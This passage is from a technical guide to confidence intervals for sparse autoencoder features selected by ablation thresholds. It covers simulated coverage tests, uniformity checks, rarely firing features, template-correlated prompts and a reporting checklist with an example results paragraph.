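2. Draw 400 prompts from the pool at random, with replacement. If the real search used 20 templates with 20 prompts each, draw 20 templates and then 20 prompts from each.
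3. Run the full selection rule on the draw, including any filter or choice of layer, and estimate the standard errors from the draw as the real search did.
4. For every selected feature, build each kind of interval under comparison: textbook, conditional, Bonferroni, and a textbook interval from a second draw that stands in for fresh prompts.
5. Record whether each interval contains the pool average, how long it is, and how far the point estimate lies above the pool average.
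6. Repeat, and tabulate the results separately for each feature.

The comparison can include newer methods, such as the intervals in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026), which are also designed for conditional coverage of the selected winners.

Ablating all 16,384 features on 40,000 prompts would take 655 million model runs, a hundred times as many as the search. With a threshold rule, each feature passes or fails on its own score, so she can ablate just 300 features with a wide range of effects and firing rates. That takes 12 million runs, less than twice as many as the search. To test a ranking or a Benjamini–Hochberg rule, she needs the whole dictionary, but she can use gradient scores, which take one backward pass per prompt. This tests the selection and the intervals, but not the accuracy of the gradients. Once she has the table of effects, each repetition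 only involves averaging and comparing saved numbers.

The median and 90th percentile of interval length are more useful than the average, which is infinite in theory for a one-sided threshold. To assess bias, a researcher can check that the median-unbiased estimate is too high in about half of the draws in which a feature passes. The estimate's typical error also matters. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* compares estimators by their mean absolute error when researchers report only significant results. For true effects near zero, the ordinary estimate was extremely biased, and the methods that add noise before selecting had the smallest errors.

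### How many repetitions

If a feature passes in $M$ repetitions and its interval's true coverage is 95%, the standard error of the measured coverage is $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05/M}$. This standard error is one percentage point for 475 passes and half a point for 1,900. Weak features rarely pass, so they need many more repetitions to reach the same precision. The table assumes a threshold of 4 and normally distributed estimates.

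| True effect (standard errors) | Chance of passing | Draws needed for 475 passes | Coverage of the textbook interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% | 15 million | 0% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 21,000 | 0% |
| 3 | 16% | 3,000 | 84% |
| 4 | 50% | 950 | 95% |
| 6 | 98% | 490 | 97% |

Rather than waste fifteen million draws on one feature, a researcher can pool the thousands of features in a dictionary that have almost no effect. About one draw in two will select one of them, so 1,000 draws give about 500 selections. She should also group the features by firing rate, because pooling can hide a calibration failure among those that fire least often. Features selected in the same draw share its prompts, so she has to treat each draw as one observation when she computes the standard error for a pooled group.

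She can use the last column to test her code. Before using real effects, she can run the experiment on artificial normal data, where the textbook interval should fail by exactly these amounts and the conditional interval should cover the true effect 95% of the time in every row.

Checks of this kind catch serious errors. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of automated auditing of code and scientific results, tested its intervals on 400 simulated datasets per setting. Two methods for paired comparisons with nominal 95% coverage had actual coverage of 41.6% and 7.5%, and the study used neither.

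### The uniformity check

The tail probability $S(\theta)$ from the conditional likelihood contains more information than a coverage count, which uses only the two ends of each interval. At the true effect, $S(\theta)$ should be uniformly distributed over the draws in which the feature passes, so a histogram of its values should be flat.

Liu and colleagues use this idea in a check that needs no pool. They resample the original data with replacement and keep the resamples in which the search makes the same choice. They then compute the tail probability in each, treating the original estimate as the true value. In their drop-the-losers example, the distribution of 300 such values was close to uniform with the correction for selection and far from uniform without it.

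They don't interpret particular departures, but the formula suggests likely causes. A small $S$ means that the feature scored higher than the correction expected.

| Shape of the histogram | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Too many values near 0 | The correction omits a selection step, such as an earlier filter; or the estimate has a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution |
| Too many values near 1 | The correction is too strong, for example because a fitted selection curve is too low at low scores |
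| Too many at both ends, for strong features | The standard errors are too small |
| Too many in the middle, for strong features | The standard errors are too large |
| A few isolated spikes | The feature fires so rarely that only a few scores are possible |
| Flat overall, sloping within groups | Errors for different kinds of features cancel |

For a feature near the cutoff, a standard error that is too small mostly adds values near 0, because the cutoff removes the low scores.

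With 300 values, the usual test of uniformity (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) detects a departure only if the two cumulative distributions differ by about 8 percentage points somewhere. Counting the values below 0.025 or above 0.975 is more sensitive. There should be about 15, give or take 4, whereas an interval with 90% coverage would produce about 30.

The version without a pool tests the correction for a feature at only one true effect. For the feature at 4.2, about 520 resamples would give 300 values, all for a true effect of 4.2 standard errors. The lower end of its interval, at −14.3, depends on how the correction behaves for much smaller effects, so a flat histogram is only weak evidence that this end is accurate. The pool experiment tests features with many different true effects, including those near zero.

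### Features that fire on few prompts

When a feature has no effect and the threshold is 4, the conditional interval relies on the normal distribution's tails at least four standard errors from the centre. The normal approximation is poor that far out for features that fire rarely.

Suppose a feature is active on 2% of prompts, or about 8 of the 400. When it is active, ablating it is equally likely to raise or lower the log-probability, and the size of the change is exponentially distributed with a mean of 2.5 nats. The feature's average effect is zero. Its variance over all prompts is $0.02 \times 2 \times 2.5^2 = 0.25$, so its standard deviation is 0.5 nats, as in the running example. Suppose for now that the researcher knows the standard error of 0.025 nats exactly. A saddlepoint approximation, which is accurate for the tails of such sums, gives the following results.

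| | Normal theory | This feature |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching a z-score of 4 | 3 in 100,000 | 36 in 100,000 |
| Share of passing scores above 4.80 | 2.5% | 15% |
| Coverage of the conditional 95% interval | 95% | 84% |

A score above 4.80 gives an interval entirely above zero, so the researcher would claim an effect for about one in seven of these features that pass. They also pass more often. If the dictionary contained only such features, a search would report about six of them, instead of one in every two searches. Coverage is little better, about 86% by the same calculation, for a feature that fires equally rarely but has a real effect of 0.05 nats and always pushes in the same direction.

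Estimating the standard error from a feature's own effects means that the feature needs at least 16 active prompts to reach a z-score of 4. This feature has that many in fewer than 1% of draws, so the search almost never finds it, even if each activation changes the output by 10 nats. If 16 prompts do activate it, all with the same effect, its z-score is 4.08 and its conditional interval runs from about −41 to 5 standard errors.

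Estimated standard errors are misleading when the sample misses rare prompts with a large opposite effect. Suppose ablating a feature lowers the log-probability by about 0.01 nats on most prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.03, but raises it by 1.99 nats on one prompt in 200. The average effect is zero. In 13% of samples of 400 prompts, none of the rare prompts appears. The estimated drop is then about 0.01 nats with a standard error of 0.0015, so the z-score is about 6.7 and the conditional interval lies well above zero. No correction for the threshold can fix this, because the rare prompts are missing from the data.

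*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares whole dictionaries and computes intervals for the uncertainty from the choice of documents. It flags a sample of documents as invalid if a feature under comparison never fires in it. The coverage guarantee holds only in the limit of many documents, so the intervals may be inaccurate for features that fire in just a few documents.

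Fresh prompts reduce the problem because a textbook interval's coverage depends only on the part of the distribution about two standard errors from its centre. For the feature with no average effect, the interval's coverage on 400 fresh prompts would be about 94% if the standard error were known. A researcher can also set a minimum number of active prompts. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) estimates a score only for features that at least 20 distinct prompts activate. A feature that fires on 2% of prompts would need about 1,000 prompts to reach 20.

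She should apply the minimum to firing rates from prompts outside the discovery set, such as the pool, where she can count activations without running ablations. If she counts activations in the discovery prompts, the minimum becomes part of the selection rule. When a feature has the same effect at every activation, its estimate is proportional to the count, so requiring 20 activations also requires a high estimate.

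### Estimated standard errors and shared templates

When effects are normally distributed, estimating their standard deviation from 400 prompts adds an error of about 3.5% to the standard error. This barely affects coverage. Among features with no effect that pass, 3.0% would score above 4.80 instead of 2.5%. But the error can greatly change an individual interval near the cutoff. A feature that would score 4.20 with the exact standard error might score 4.06 or 4.35, putting the lower end of its interval around −60 or −6, respectively.

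The estimated standard error is less accurate when the effects have heavy tails. Its relative error is about $\sqrt{(\kappa-1)/4n}$, where $\kappa$ is the average fourth power of the centred effects divided by the squared variance. Normally distributed effects have $\kappa = 3$. The feature that is active on 2% of prompts has $\kappa = 300$, so its estimated standard error is typically wrong by around 40%.

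Shared templates do more damage than either. Suppose again that the 400 prompts come from 20 templates and that differences between templates account for 20% of the variance. The correct standard error of the average is

$$0.5\,\sqrt{\frac{0.2}{20}+\frac{0.8}{400}} = 0.055 \text{ nats},$$

more than twice the 0.025 that assumes independent prompts. A reported z-score of 4 is really 1.8, and 3.4% of features with no effect would pass. In a dictionary where no feature had any effect, more than 500 would. The conditional interval would have less than 60% coverage for them, because it also relies on the wrong standard error.

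The remedy is to average the effects within each template and compute the standard error from the 20 averages. But with only 20 averages, the score has much heavier tails than a normal distribution. Even if the averages are normally distributed, a feature with no effect reaches a score of 4 about twelve times as often as it would if the score were normal. Adding templates would help, but adding countries to the same templates would barely reduce the standard error.

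### Coverage tests in the literature

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a coverage test of conditional-likelihood intervals on SAE features. The evidence for these intervals comes from simulations with normal or nearly normal data and from other fields, so a team that uses them on a dictionary should run its own test.

The closest published test is a simulation by Guo and colleagues. They generated sparse activations resembling those of an SAE, took the true values from a million random draws, and computed intervals in 1,000 simulated datasets per setting, with groups of prompts the same size as in their real experiments. Nominal 95% intervals for a gradient-based ablation effect contained the true value in 94% of datasets. For the error from replacing the model's average gradient with a regression slope, this coverage was only 82–84%. In another test, with groups of three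 to five prompts, intervals built around a slightly biased estimator had 35–56% coverage, compared with 96–97% for an unbiased one. Guo and colleagues did not correct any of these intervals for selection, because they chose their features on separate prompts.

Asiaee tested the betting and Hoeffding intervals on a small image classifier, using 500 runs per setting and a true value computed from 100,000 draws. Some runs checked the results every ten samples and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a given value. Across three confidence levels, coverage was 93–100% for the betting intervals and 100% for the Hoeffding intervals. These results support the intervals under repeated checking, but the experiment did not test selection from many candidates, because each run evaluated one simplified network fixed in advance.

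### What a calibrated interval leaves open

Asiaee separates estimating a causal quantity from deciding whether that quantity captures the mechanism of interest. Intervals help only with the estimate, so they can contain the true value 95% of the time even when the quantity doesn't capture that mechanism.

For example, a calibrated interval for a regression slope can exclude the effect of an intervention. Suppose two features always fire together with equal strength, and the output depends only on the second, with a slope of 1. Regressing the output on the first feature also gives a slope of 1, but ablating that feature changes nothing. Adding prompts only narrows the interval around 1. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that two models can agree on every ordinary prompt and still respond differently to an intervention, because the intervention can move activations in directions that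 ordinary prompts don't.

One set of experiments on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B used an activation-based method to select features for tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. The median effect of a small steering step, estimated from the gradient, was only 3–5% of what the method's regression predicted. Among ablations that had any effect, the regression predicted the right direction in only 17–35%. One reason for these errors is that the regression used only activations at the last token of the prompt. For about a third of the selected feature–task pairs in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the gradient estimate showed a noticeable ablation effect but the regression predicted almost no change, nearly always because the feature never fired at that token.

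The gap also affected which features a researcher would choose. Sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient had larger ablation effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by regression coefficient, in every combination of model and task.

A measured ablation effect avoids this gap, but it doesn't show what a feature means. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used ablation to test a common kind of interpretation based on enrichment, where a feature is taken to stand for a token because that token follows the feature's activations far more often than usual. The study tested the most enriched features of four SAEs, two each for Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

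Ablation supported the interpretations of 45% of features, compared with 0.5% of controls. The 45% is an average across SAEs, which ranged from 24% to 58%. Enrichment is therefore evidence about a feature's role, but more than half of the interpretations based on it were wrong or unconfirmed in this test.

Many of the failures are best described as unconfirmed, because a feature that fails one test may still do what its label says. To measure the test's sensitivity, the study also ablated directions chosen by gradient to affect the token. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these directions. In Pythia-410M, ablating them often had the opposite of the expected effect, so the directions could not validate the test in that model. A second test, which activated features where they were normally inactive, supported 65% of the interpretations, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests.

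In the running example, an effect of 0.15 nats on the language questions isn't enough to call the feature a "languages" feature. Ablating it might lower the log-probability of right answers to questions about rivers just as much. To find out, the researcher has to measure the feature's effect on other questions and compare the feature with others that are about equally active.

The interval also treats the dictionary as fixed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranks SAE features by the damage from ablating them and looks for counterparts in SAEs trained from other random seeds. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. A few unusually large activations create one dominant direction, which each SAE reconstructs from a different combination of features. Training the SAEs without that direction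 raised the share of top features with a counterpart to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Any of the unmatched features could have had a precise, calibrated interval, because new prompts do not change the dictionary.

### What to report

Asiaee's checklist for interpretability experiments covers the distributions of prompts and interventions, the score, and any correction for scanning many components. For features selected from a dictionary, a reader needs somewhat more:

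- **Prompts:** where they came from, how many there were, and how many templates they share.
- **Effect:** the output, the alteration and its baseline, and whether the numbers come from real ablations or gradients.
- **Dictionary:** its size, layer and training seed, and whether the reported features have counterparts in another seed.
- **Search:** every layer, metric and set of prompts tried, and the number of candidates in each.
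- **Selection rule:** all its steps and cutoffs, as code where possible, and any point at which a person made a choice.
- **Results:** every feature that passed, with its z-score, the number of prompts that activated it, and its estimate and interval before and after correction.
- **Coverage:** whether the interval promises conditional or unconditional coverage, and how the researcher computed the standard error.
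- **Calibration:** the number of repetitions, and the measured coverage by size of effect and firing rate.
- **Follow-up:** the effect on fresh prompts and on unrelated outputs, or a statement that nobody has measured them.

For the running example, a results paragraph might read as follows. The activation counts and calibration figures are illustrative.

> We ablated all 16,384 features of one SAE (layer 12, seed 0) on 400 independently written questions about the languages people speak in different countries. We report every feature whose ablation lowered the log-probability of the right answer by at least 4 standard errors. We chose this threshold before the search and tried no other layers or metrics. Two features passed. Feature A (z = 6.0, active on 310 prompts) has an estimated effect of 0.149 nats, with a 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.199 conditional on passing. Feature B (z = 4.2, active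 on 120 prompts) has a conditional interval of −0.357 to 0.141, so we cannot tell the direction of its effect. The uncorrected intervals were 0.101 to 0.199 and 0.056 to 0.154. We repeated the search on 3,000 random draws from a pool of 40,000 similar questions. For each feature that passed in at least 500 draws, the conditional intervals contained its average effect over the pool in 92–97% of the draws where it passed. The results apply to this dictionary and to setting features to zero. We have not measured either feature on fresh prompts or on other kinds of question, so we do not claim that Feature A is specific to languages.
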